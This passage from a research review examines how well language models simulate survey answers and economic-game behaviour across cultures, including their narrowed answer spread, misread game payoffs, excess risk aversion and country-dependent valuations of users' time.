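where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of real and simulated people who answered k or lower.

Simulation B's answers have the right spread but are centred on the wrong value, and only the Wasserstein distance shows this error. Simulation C scores perfectly on both measures because its answers, taken together, match those of the real people. However, they are matched to the wrong individuals, so it has the largest individual errors. It would be good enough for estimating how many people condone fare-dodging, but not for identifying them.

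### Spread in twelve countries

Ziaei used both measures on 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey. The respondents came from five WEIRD countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). A short portrait of each respondent placed them on the two axes of the cultural map and described their trust in others, community involvement and religion. The six questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, homosexuality, and wife-beating.

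Always giving the most common answer to each question would match 52.6% of the real answers. GPT-4o matched 52.8%, and the other ten off-the-shelf models each matched less than 52.6%. Giving the most common answer to each question in each country would match 63.2%, more than any model in the study. Judging simulations by accuracy alone therefore rewards those in which everyone from the same country gives the same answers.

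Ziaei compared successive versions of one model to see when the spread disappears. The versions were Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the Tulu 3 assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built from it in three stages. The first stage, instruction tuning, used examples of good responses. The second used pairs of better and worse responses, and the third rewarded answers that a program could check. Ziaei then trained the second-stage model further on World Values Survey answers to 15 other questions.

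| Version | Accuracy (%) | Spread retention | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training with checkable rewards | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model after survey training | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

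Instruction tuning halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gap between WEIRD and other countries also appeared at this stage, which suggests that post-training is one cause of the skew. Most of the other post-trained models had a similar gap, but Qwen 3.5 9B, a small Chinese model, had almost none.

Training on survey answers made the model the most accurate in the study but also narrowed its answers further. Outside the WEIRD countries, the model's retention ranged from 0.60 in China to 0.11 in Nigeria.

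A model trained on survey data answered 1, "never justifiable", to all 1,544 prompts about wife-beating. It was right 79% of the time because most people answer 1. But the standard deviation of its answers was zero, compared with 2.95 among real Kenyans, 1.99 among Nigerians and 1.73 among Bangladeshis. GPT-4o's answers didn't vary within any country either, although it had no survey training. The models' answers about the importance of family also varied much less than real people's, but this mattered little because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

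### Other questions and groups

There are only six questions, and two of them are among the survey items on which the portraits' value labels are based. Leaving those two out lowered the most accurate model's retention from 0.50 to 0.43, so they do not explain the narrowing.

Newer models also vary too little when they predict life satisfaction. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, asked six of them to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents in 66 countries and territories. The average standard deviation within an income group was 2.17 for people and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the models, or 40% to 76% of the human figure. The models did reproduce the finding that life satisfaction varies most among people who place themselves in the lowest income group. The standard deviation in that group was 45% above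 average for real people and 58% above average for Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher could therefore learn something from these models about which income groups are most divided, but would greatly underestimate the number of very unhappy people.

Free-text answers are too uniform as well. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 Americans from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They collected 100 answers per group and question and sorted them into five categories. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. When asked what life is like for a non-binary person, the models often described the same difficulty, having one's pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants also described misconceptions about who counts as non-binary,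 and one went by both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening, the loss of variation within a group, to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation seems incomplete, since a perfectly pre-trained model would still express rare views as often as they appear in its corpus. Their argument that flattening harms some groups more than others is stronger. Outsiders have long portrayed members of marginalized groups as all alike, and a simulation with too little variation repeats that portrayal.

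The loss matters most on questions that divide people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and psychological tests, and compared 45 models with the human distributions of answers. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an equal split between the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If people split 70–30 on a question, a model that predicts 90–10 is as far off as an equal split, so it scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall.

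Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured disagreement among people by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76–24 on a yes-or-no question. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, and single questions probably vary much more.

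On benchmark questions chosen because groups answered them differently, naming a group in the prompt lowered the models' prediction score by 1.2 points for gender and 9.9 for religious practice. On a test of Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others, several of the best models predicted people's answers less accurately than if they had assumed an equal split among the options. Developers train assistants not to express such attitudes, though some real people hold them.

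### Why a good guess varies less than people do

Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives one best guess for each person. If X is the profile in the prompt and Y the person's answer, the variance of the answers has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The variance in people's answers combines variation between the average answers of different profiles and variation among people who share a profile. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer for the profile. A model that always gave this guess would reproduce the variation between profiles but none of the variation within them, so its spread retention would be √(Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)). If profiles account for 10% of the variance, retention would be √0.10, or about 0.32.

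Ziaei estimated this floor by grouping survey respondents with matching profiles. It averaged 0.31, but the model trained on survey answers was well above it in some countries and below it in others:

| Country | Expected from best guesses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Germany | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Indonesia | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 0.38 | 0.16 |
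| Nigeria | 0.31 | 0.11 |

In Nigeria, the model's answers showed about a third of the spread expected from the profiles alone. Real Nigerians with different profiles gave measurably different answers, so a lack of detail in the profiles can't fully explain the shortfall.

Part of the shortfall may arise because the model guesses the most common answer instead of the average one. Suppose 60% of Nigerians with one profile and 80% with another answer 1. Their averages probably differ, but guessing 1 for everyone in both groups would produce the most exact matches. This would fit the model's high accuracy in Nigeria and in Ethiopia, where it matched 66.5% of the answers. It is unclear how much of the shortfall this explains, and the model may also have too little information about how Nigerians differ from each other.

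The American and German figures have the opposite problem. A retention of twice the floor suggests that the model's answers depend on the profile more than real people's answers do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found this pattern in a study of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. The researchers gave two models 31 facts about each person, including 21 personal values, and asked 15 questions about trust, politics, religion and other subjects. The table splits the variance of the answers into the part the profile predicts and the rest, with total human variance set to 1.

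| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variation | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Gemini's total variance gives a high spread retention, about √0.87 = 0.93, but most of that variance was between kinds of people. Among people with similar profiles, retention was only about √(0.26 / 0.81) = 0.57 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini. The models relied heavily on the personal value closest in meaning to the question, so they exaggerated the differences between people with different values and understated the differences between people with similar values. Their answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the real respondents' answers. Researchers should therefore calculate spread retention within groups of similar people as well as for the whole population.

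### When a wide spread is only noise

The base model's retention of 1.22 probably doesn't show that it had learned how varied people are and that post-training masked this. Ziaei took each model's single most probable answer to each prompt, so the base model's spread came entirely from differences between the prompts. Since real people's profiles explain only about a tenth of the variance in their answers, the base model must have responded to the profiles far more strongly than they justified.

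On questions about wife-beating, Qwen 3.5 9B had a retention of 1.20, fairly close to the ideal, but it matched only 18.5% of the answers. Its simulated people disagreed mostly because many gave answers that few real people give.

Other evidence suggests that base models do reflect some of the disagreement among real people. In Ziaei's study, the base model had the smallest Wasserstein distance of all the models, at 0.52. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. The models answered in their own words, and another model assigned each answer to one of the survey's four options. The base models' answers were closer to the human distribution in every comparison.

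The base models also reflected which groups differ most. Across six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, the rank correlation between simulated and real differences was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained ones. The base models made the differences about 30% too small, while the post-trained models made them about twice as large as the real ones. Yet by total variation distance, which ignores how far apart two options are on the scale, the base models were closer to the real answers than an equal split across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The spread in their answers comes partly from knowledge and partly from noise, and a study of American economic opinions can't show how much comes from each when the models simulate Kenyans.

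Matching the spread of real answers does not show that a model can predict how individuals differ. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined a GPT-4.1 model that other researchers had trained on participants' earlier answers. The training raised its median spread retention from 0.63 to a nearly perfect 0.93. But the model became worse at predicting how each person differed from the average, and the correlation between its average answers and the real ones fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

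Most of the variation between people that models miss comes from stable differences, not random changes of mind. Ahn and colleagues found that when participants in another dataset answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variance around each question's average was stable.

### Attempts to restore the spread

Making the model's choice of words more random did little to increase variation in Ziaei's test. The temperature, T, controls this randomness. A program raises each option's probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature near 0 almost always selects the most probable option, while 1 uses the model's own probabilities. When Ziaei raised the temperature of the survey-trained model from 0 to 1, only 3.7% of the answers changed and retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model gave nearly all its probability to one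 answer.

Higher temperatures cause other problems. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its text became nonsensical before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* that answers on a rating scale remain readable, but their average moves. If a model answers 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 73%, 18% and 9%, its average answer is 1.36. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 54%, 27% and 19%, which spreads the answers out but also raises the average to 1.65, closer to the middle of the scale.

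Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding Qwen 3.5 9B for matching individuals changed almost nothing. A second version rewarded each answer according to how common it was among real respondents in the same country. This raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but cut retention from 0.73 to 0.21. The most common answer earned the highest reward, so the model learned to give it more often instead of reproducing the proportions found among real respondents.

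In a third attempt, Ziaei took 95% of the answers from the survey-trained model and 5% from Qwen without survey training. On data not used to choose these percentages, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 in Nigeria. The Wasserstein distance fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

Even this modest gain may overstate how accurately the mixture simulated people. If one model always answered 1 to the question about wife-beating and another always answered 10, taking 5% of the answers from the second would give a standard deviation of 9 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 1.96, almost the same as the real Nigerian figure of 1.99. Yet neither model would distinguish between any two Nigerians, and the mixture's average would be 1.45, well below the real 2.23.

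A researcher can ask the model what share of people with a given profile would choose each option, then draw answers at random from those shares, instead of asking for one person's answer. With GPT-4o, this raised retention on the wife-beating question from 0 to 1.02, where 1 matches the variation among real people. Average retention across all six questions rose from 0.61 to 1.34, which is too high, and on the importance of family the simulated people disagreed twice as much as real ones. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, but some of that loss was inevitable. If people split 60–40 on a question, always giving the majority answer matches 60% of them, while drawing at random from the correct shares matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

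Researchers who need only the distribution can use a model's stated shares instead of simulating individuals. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models were generally better than base models at stating shares. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average total variation distance of 0.14 from the real distributions, compared with 0.27 for an equal split. Stated shares are a reasonable choice for a survey question, but they cannot replace simulated people who have to bargain, cooperate or respond to each other.

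## Testing economic behaviour: sharing, cooperation, risk and waiting

People's stated values don't reliably predict what they do with money. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, have a strong ethic of sharing, but when experimenters gave them a sum to divide with an anonymous member of their community, they most often gave a tenth of it or less. A model trained on descriptions of Hadza sharing but not on this experiment would probably predict larger gifts. Researchers who simulate bargaining, cooperation or risk-taking therefore need to check the simulated people's decisions as well as their survey answers.

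### Four games and how people play them

Economists study such decisions with games simple enough to run almost anywhere. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing. A dictator's gift shows how much a person gives freely, while an ultimatum offer also depends on what the first player expects the second to refuse. Players who cared only about their own money would give nothing as dictators and accept any ultimatum offer above zero.

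In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used groups of three in which each player could contribute 10 or nothing. A player's payoff in each round was

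payoff = r × (total contributions) / 3 − (own contribution),

where r is the number by which the experimenter multiplies the pool. With r = 2, the payoffs are:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 10 | 13.33 |

Contributing costs a player 3.33 whatever the others do. But each player gains 10 if all three contribute, and nothing if none do.

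The prisoner's dilemma creates the same conflict between two players. In the version that several studies of language models use, two suspects under interrogation each choose between options A and B and try to keep their own penalty low:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You get 6 | You get 0 |
| You choose B | You get 10 | You get 2 |

Option A gives the lower penalty whatever the other player does, so A is defection. If both choose B, however, each gets a penalty of 2 instead of the 6 they would get if both chose A, so B is cooperation. When the same two players meet for several rounds, they can reward or punish each other's earlier choices.

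Field experiments have found large differences between societies in the ultimatum and dictator games. González Bonorino and colleagues collected results in which the most common ultimatum offer was 15% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, and 50% among the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. The Hadza rejected 24% of offers, while the Aché and the Tsimané of Bolivia rejected none. In the dictator game, the Tsimané and the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, most often gave half.

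Researchers connect these differences to daily life. Aché hunters share meat equally among households, regardless of who made the catch. The Machiguenga and Tsimané cooperate mainly within the family, so they may feel little obligation to an anonymous partner. Market involvement and community size also seem to matter. These explanations are plausible, but researchers often proposed them after seeing the results. A model trained on them can produce a convincing reason for almost any offer.

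### How models play when no culture is named

As with opinions, the baseline is how a model plays when the prompt names no culture. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 valid answers from each of four models for each of five decisions, and compared them with the answers of human players from an earlier study. One decision was how many of 100 boxes to open in the bomb risk game. The player earns money for each box opened but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest average earnings.

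The table shows the statistically significant differences from the human players. A dash means that the researchers reported none.

| Decision | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift as dictator | Larger | Larger | – | Larger |
| Ultimatum offer | – | – | – | Larger |
| Smallest offer accepted | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| Public goods contribution | – | Larger | – | Smaller |
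| Bomb risk game | More cautious | Less cautious | More cautious | Less cautious |

The models differed from people in most of the games, but they also differed from each other, sometimes in opposite directions. A researcher therefore needs a baseline of the default behaviour of the particular model used in the simulation, rather than of language models in general.

GPT-4o gave exactly half in the dictator game and accepted as little as $1 out of $100 in the ultimatum game, in all 100 trials of each. DeepSeek always contributed half of its money to the public good. Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each decision by the length of its scale and averaged the results. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.030 for DeepSeek, 0.110 for Qwen and 0.218 for Llama. Dividing each model's average by the human average gives a rough spread retention of 0.23 for GPT-4o,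 0.13 for DeepSeek, 0.48 for Qwen and 0.94 for Llama.

Even so, GPT-4o passed the study's version of a Turing test in every game, while Llama failed in two. The test draws one answer from the model and one from the human players, then checks which is more common among people. A model that always gave the most common human answer would pass easily, so the test rewards a simulation in which everyone behaves alike, as do the accuracy scores in Ziaei's study of survey answers.

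Telling the models to act as a person of a particular gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation significantly changed 35.7% of the comparisons. Replacing an open question with a list of 21 amounts changed 55%. The difference between these percentages could be chance (p = 0.084), but the answer format clearly matters, so a cross-cultural comparison needs the same format for every population. In González Bonorino and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 had to accept or refuse one offer at a time, and it rejected almost every ultimatum offer of half or less. GPT-4o accepted $1 when asked for the smallest acceptable amount. The two models differ, but the question format may explain part of this contrast.

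### Six synthetic societies

González Bonorino and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to give a model the behaviour of societies about which little text exists. They called their simulated players synthetic cultural agents and built one each for the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami:

1. A program searched Google for "What characterizes the Hadza tribe?", or the same question about another society, and downloaded the text of the top results.
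2. It divided the text into overlapping pieces of 2,000 words and selected the ten pieces most relevant to the request for a profile.
3. A larger model used these pieces to write a cultural profile that covered daily life, kinship, social organization, politics, economic system and values.
4. GPT-3.5 received the profile with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the society.
5. The researchers described a game with $10 at stake, which the prompt equated with a day's work. They proposed one split at a time, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and asked for a yes or no with reasons.
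6. They repeated each question 100 times.

Using GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus for the decisions brought no significant improvement, so they kept the cheaper model.

In the revised version of *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja recommend using the agents to explore hypotheses and pilot experiments, but not to replace human participants. Fieldwork in remote communities is expensive and can disrupt people's lives, so it makes sense to find bad questions before travelling. The researchers demonstrated this use with the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. The experiment needs two objects that participants like about equally, and the Aché agent suggested palm pith and guava. When given the guava, it declined to swap it for the palm pith, which it had just said it preferred.

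The researchers describe the agents' behaviour in the games as qualitatively similar to that of real people. They note that none of the agents was purely selfish, that the societies differed significantly, and that the Hadza agent rejected low offers more often than the Machiguenga and Tsimané agents did. The next table compares their human and simulated results.

| Society | Ultimatum offers people rejected | Offers of 10–30% the agent rejected | People's most common gift as dictator | Times the agent agreed to give nothing (of 100) |
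|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 24% | 77% | 0–10% | 7 |
| Machiguenga | 4.8% | 54% | No data | 20 |
| Orma | 4% | 72% | 50% | 11 |
| Tsimané | 0% | 68% | 50% | 21 |
| Aché | 0% | 73% | No data | 3 |
| Yanomami | No data | 91% | No data | 1 |

The agents rejected far more offers than people did, partly because the human figures include generous offers. But even when offers were 20% or less, Hadza participants rejected only 43% and Machiguenga participants only 10%. Among the five societies with human data, the Hadza had the highest rejection rate for both people and agents, but the rest of the order does not match, and the rank correlation between human and agent rejection rates is only about 0.2.

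Most agents also offered too much. The Machiguenga agent agreed to offer 60% in 75 of 100 trials and 20% in only 7, although real Machiguenga most often offered 15%. Some agents rejected generous offers. The Yanomami agent accepted the whole $10 in only 38 trials, and the Hadza agent refused $6 in one trial because taking more than the proposer would violate Hadza egalitarianism. It seems to have applied a value from its profile where real people might take the money.

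The dictator game results are even harder to defend. The six agents agreed to only 178 of 6,600 proposed splits (2.7%), and none accepted an equal split more than 4 times in 100. A real dictator has to choose some division, so refusing nearly all of them does not correspond to any human behaviour. The prompt's wording may explain the refusals. It asked the agent to accept an experimenter's proposal to give "at most" a certain amount, without explaining what would happen if it refused.

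The agents rarely agreed to keep everything, and when they did, the differences between societies were the opposite of those among real people. The Tsimané agent agreed three times as often as the Hadza agent, whereas real Tsimané most often gave half and real Hadza gave little or nothing. The researchers cite the contrast between the more selfish Tsimané and Machiguenga agents and the less selfish Aché agent as support for their method. But nobody seems to have published a dictator game with the Aché or the Machiguenga, so half of this comparison rests on anthropological descriptions rather than people's decisions.

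All 100 answers from the Hadza agent came from the same profile and the same model, and varied only because the program chose words at random, so they are not a sample of individuals. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that each agent represents a typical member and that they did not model variation within the population. Their small p-values therefore show that different prompts produced different answers. Asking 1,000 times would make the p-values smaller but would still not sample any Hadza people. To test whether the differences come from the societies rather than the particular pages found, the researchers would have to build many profiles of each society from different sources.

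Outsiders wrote most of those sources. The Hadza search results included Wikipedia, National Geographic, a radio report on gut bacteria and a blog post calling the Hadza way of life "Depression-Proof". The researchers acknowledge that most such text comes from WEIRD authors and suggest using songs and stories recorded by ethnographers. They also concede that the study does not rule out leakage, but argue that even results the model merely repeats are useful if they make the agent more representative. Such repetition could help reproduce a known experiment, but it gives no reason to trust the Yanomami agent.

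Despite these problems, simulated agents can still be used in piloting to find faulty questions. If an agent refuses 97% of proposals, that is good evidence that the question needs rewriting, and running the simulation costs almost nothing. But sensible answers from an agent do not show that Hadza participants will understand the question, and the simulated offers are too far from the real ones to predict a result. González Bonorino and colleagues propose the right test of such predictions, which is to simulate a population that nobody has studied, record the predictions and then run the experiment.

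### Cooperation in different languages

Researchers can also look for cultural differences by changing the language of the prompt, which doesn't require them to describe a culture. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten rounds of the public goods game in English and Vietnamese, in groups of three copies of the same model. In both languages, the models contributed more when the experimenter multiplied the pool by a larger number, as people generally do. At first they contributed about 40% to 60% of the time, but they stopped contributing sooner in Vietnamese than in English.

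The size of the gap depended on the model and its instructions. When instructed to be selfish, all three models contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language. When instructed to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral's rates were nearly the same in both languages. The averages came from only six to ten games per condition, so small gaps could easily be noise.

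In the prisoner's dilemma, Huynh and colleagues also found that models defected most often in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. They attribute this to "Linguistic-Cultural Priming", the idea that a language brings its speakers' norms with it. That explanation would need evidence that Vietnamese speakers cooperate less than English speakers in the same game, but the study had no human players.

A larger experiment by several of the same researchers suggests a less interesting cause. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 games with five models in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In each game, they multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the game, just as a price is the same in cents or dollars, so a player trying only to minimise its penalties should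 play the same way at every scale.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 64 |

Changing only the units moved Grok from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. Larger numbers made GPT and Grok more cooperative and Qwen slightly less cooperative. People also react to higher stakes, but usually modestly and mainly when the sums are large compared with their income. This matters for any comparison between countries because converting a payoff from dollars to Vietnamese dong multiplies the number by tens of thousands. A researcher could easily mistake an effect of the larger numbers for a difference between Americans and Vietnamese.

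The effect of scale varied about twofold between languages within each model. However, the most cooperative language differed between models, which is hard to explain if each language carries its speakers' habits of cooperation. The prompts were also not equivalent, since the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the model to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as five different prompts and conclude that the differences in their results do not identify a cultural mechanism.

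Each player also had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, by 91 percentage points at the two smallest scales and 68 points at the others. Grok did the same, by 44 and 30 points respectively. Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona at larger scales, but this reversed at the two smallest, where no penalty exceeded 1.

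Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but confusing penalties with rewards would produce this reversal. If the numbers in the game were rewards, B would earn a higher reward whatever the other player did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but two players would do better both choosing A than both choosing B. A would then be the cooperative choice, and a selfish player would choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation. Huynh and colleagues suspected a similar mistake in their own study, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximize penalties instead of minimizing them when it played in Vietnamese with small numbers.

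Weak comprehension therefore explains the language gaps at least as well as culture does. A researcher could separate the two by asking each model, in each language, to state the penalty for every combination of choices and to say whether a higher number is better. If a gap disappears after excluding the models that fail this check, misunderstanding probably caused it. Any remaining gap still needs to be compared with results from people who play the same game in the same languages.

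### Choosing between lotteries

Only one experiment in this section compares a model's choices with those of the particular people it was imitating. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Each person had made nine or ten choices between lotteries or between a lottery and a guaranteed sum. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to make the same choices. They repeated each choice three times and kept the majority answer.

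To compare people with models, they estimated one number for risk aversion from the choices. The constant relative risk aversion formula gives the value, or utility, of receiving a sum x:

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

When r is 0, a person cares only about the average payoff. A positive r means that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, so the person will give up some average payoff for certainty. A negative r means that the person seeks risk. (At r = 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of x.)

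In three of the Sydney questions, the lottery paid 0.5 or 20 with equal probability, an average of 10.25. The alternative was a certain 8, 6 or 4. The estimate for people in Sydney was r = 0.42, so a typical participant would value the lottery as follows:

1. The exponent is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Dividing by 1 − r does not affect the comparison here, so we can leave it out.
2. The two payoffs give 20^0.58 = 5.68 and 0.5^0.58 = 0.67, with an average of 3.18.
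3. A certain 8 gives 8^0.58 = 3.34, which is more than 3.18, so the person takes the 8.
4. The certain sum with the same value as the lottery is 3.18^(1/0.58), or about 7.3. The person would therefore choose the lottery over a certain 6 or 4.

The models' estimates lead to different choices:

| | r | Lottery is worth | Against a certain 8 | Against a certain 6 | Against a certain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
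| People in Sydney | 0.420 | 7.3 | Certain sum | Lottery | Lottery |
| o1-mini | 0.641 | 5.6 | Certain sum | Certain sum | Lottery |
| GPT-4o | 1.387 | 1.7 | Certain sum | Certain sum | Certain sum |

GPT-4o's simulated Sydneysiders would choose a certain 4 over a gamble that pays 10.25 on average. An insurer that relied on these simulations would greatly overestimate what real customers would pay to avoid risk.

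| City | Participants | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

In all four cities, GPT-4o was more cautious than the people it imitated. So was o1-mini in three of them, but in Hong Kong it was less cautious, an exception to the study's summary that both models are more risk-averse than humans. The excess caution is surprising because the prompt included an instruction to focus on expected values, which should have encouraged the models to take more of the favourable lotteries.

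As with survey averages, the model with the smaller errors, o1-mini, was worse at comparing places. GPT-4o ranked the four cities in the same order as the human data, while o1-mini put Dhaka first instead of Hong Kong. The comparison between Sydney and Hong Kong is the clearest, because the Hong Kong lotteries used the Sydney amounts multiplied by 100, which doesn't affect the formula. People in Hong Kong were more cautious than people in Sydney. GPT-4o reproduced the direction of this difference, but o1-mini reversed it.

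Even here, culture is only one possible reason for the differences between the human participants. Those in Sydney were on average 12 years younger than those in Hong Kong, and 80% were men, compared with 45% in Hong Kong. The Dhaka participants were mainly taxi drivers, all of them men and none with a degree. The lotteries in Dhaka and Nanjing also differed from those in the other two cities.

Song and colleagues saw little resemblance between the human and simulated distributions. The models' risk preferences formed a similar bell shape in every city, while the human distributions varied and sometimes had nearly two peaks. However, the study's method lets r vary only with age, gender, education and income, so it gives the same estimate to people who match on all four and can't show how much risk-taking varies among them. Keeping only the majority answer out of three further reduces the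 models' variation.

The researchers also tested whether Chinese prompts would improve the simulations of Hong Kong and Nanjing, where most of the original participants had answered in Chinese. In all four comparisons, the Chinese prompts moved the estimates further from the human results. The largest change was in GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing, which rose from 0.357 with English prompts to 0.951 with Chinese prompts. The human figure was 0.130.

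Song and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models learned too little from Chinese text. The finding is better evidence than the cooperation experiments provide, because the models' choices can be compared with human ones. It shows that a prompt in the population's own language can make a simulation worse, though Chinese prompts may not have the same effect on newer models, particularly those from Chinese developers.

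### Accepting a delay on someone's behalf

He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested how models value another person's time in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*. They told five models to make all decisions for a user who had just arrived at an appointment and had no other commitments that day. The user could wait another 60 minutes in exchange for a refund. The researchers varied only the user's country (all 193 UN members) and the size of the refund (49 amounts between $1 and $25). They asked each question five times and repeated the experiment with two other wordings.

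For each country, they then estimated the refund at which the model would switch from no to yes. They fitted a curve for the probability of accepting a refund of x dollars:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·x))

The acceptance threshold is the refund at which this probability is 50%, or x = −a / b. If a = −6 and b = 0.5, for example, the threshold is $12. The researchers recorded thresholds below $1 as $1 and those above $25 as $25. The table gives average thresholds in dollars across the three wordings.

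| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

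All five models set the highest price for making European users wait, and four set the lowest for African users. GLM-5.2 would make an African user wait an hour for about a dollar, but a European only for six times as much. The choice of model made an even bigger difference than the user's origin, since Mistral's price for Africans was higher than three of the other models' prices for Europeans.

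Part of this pattern depends on the prompt's wording. Under one version, Mistral's threshold was $25 for every country, and Claude's was $25 for most. GPT-5.4 Mini treated nearly all countries alike under another version but distinguished between continents under the other two. DeepSeek's and GLM's answers varied much less across versions, so the evidence for a gap between Africa and Europe is strongest for these two models.

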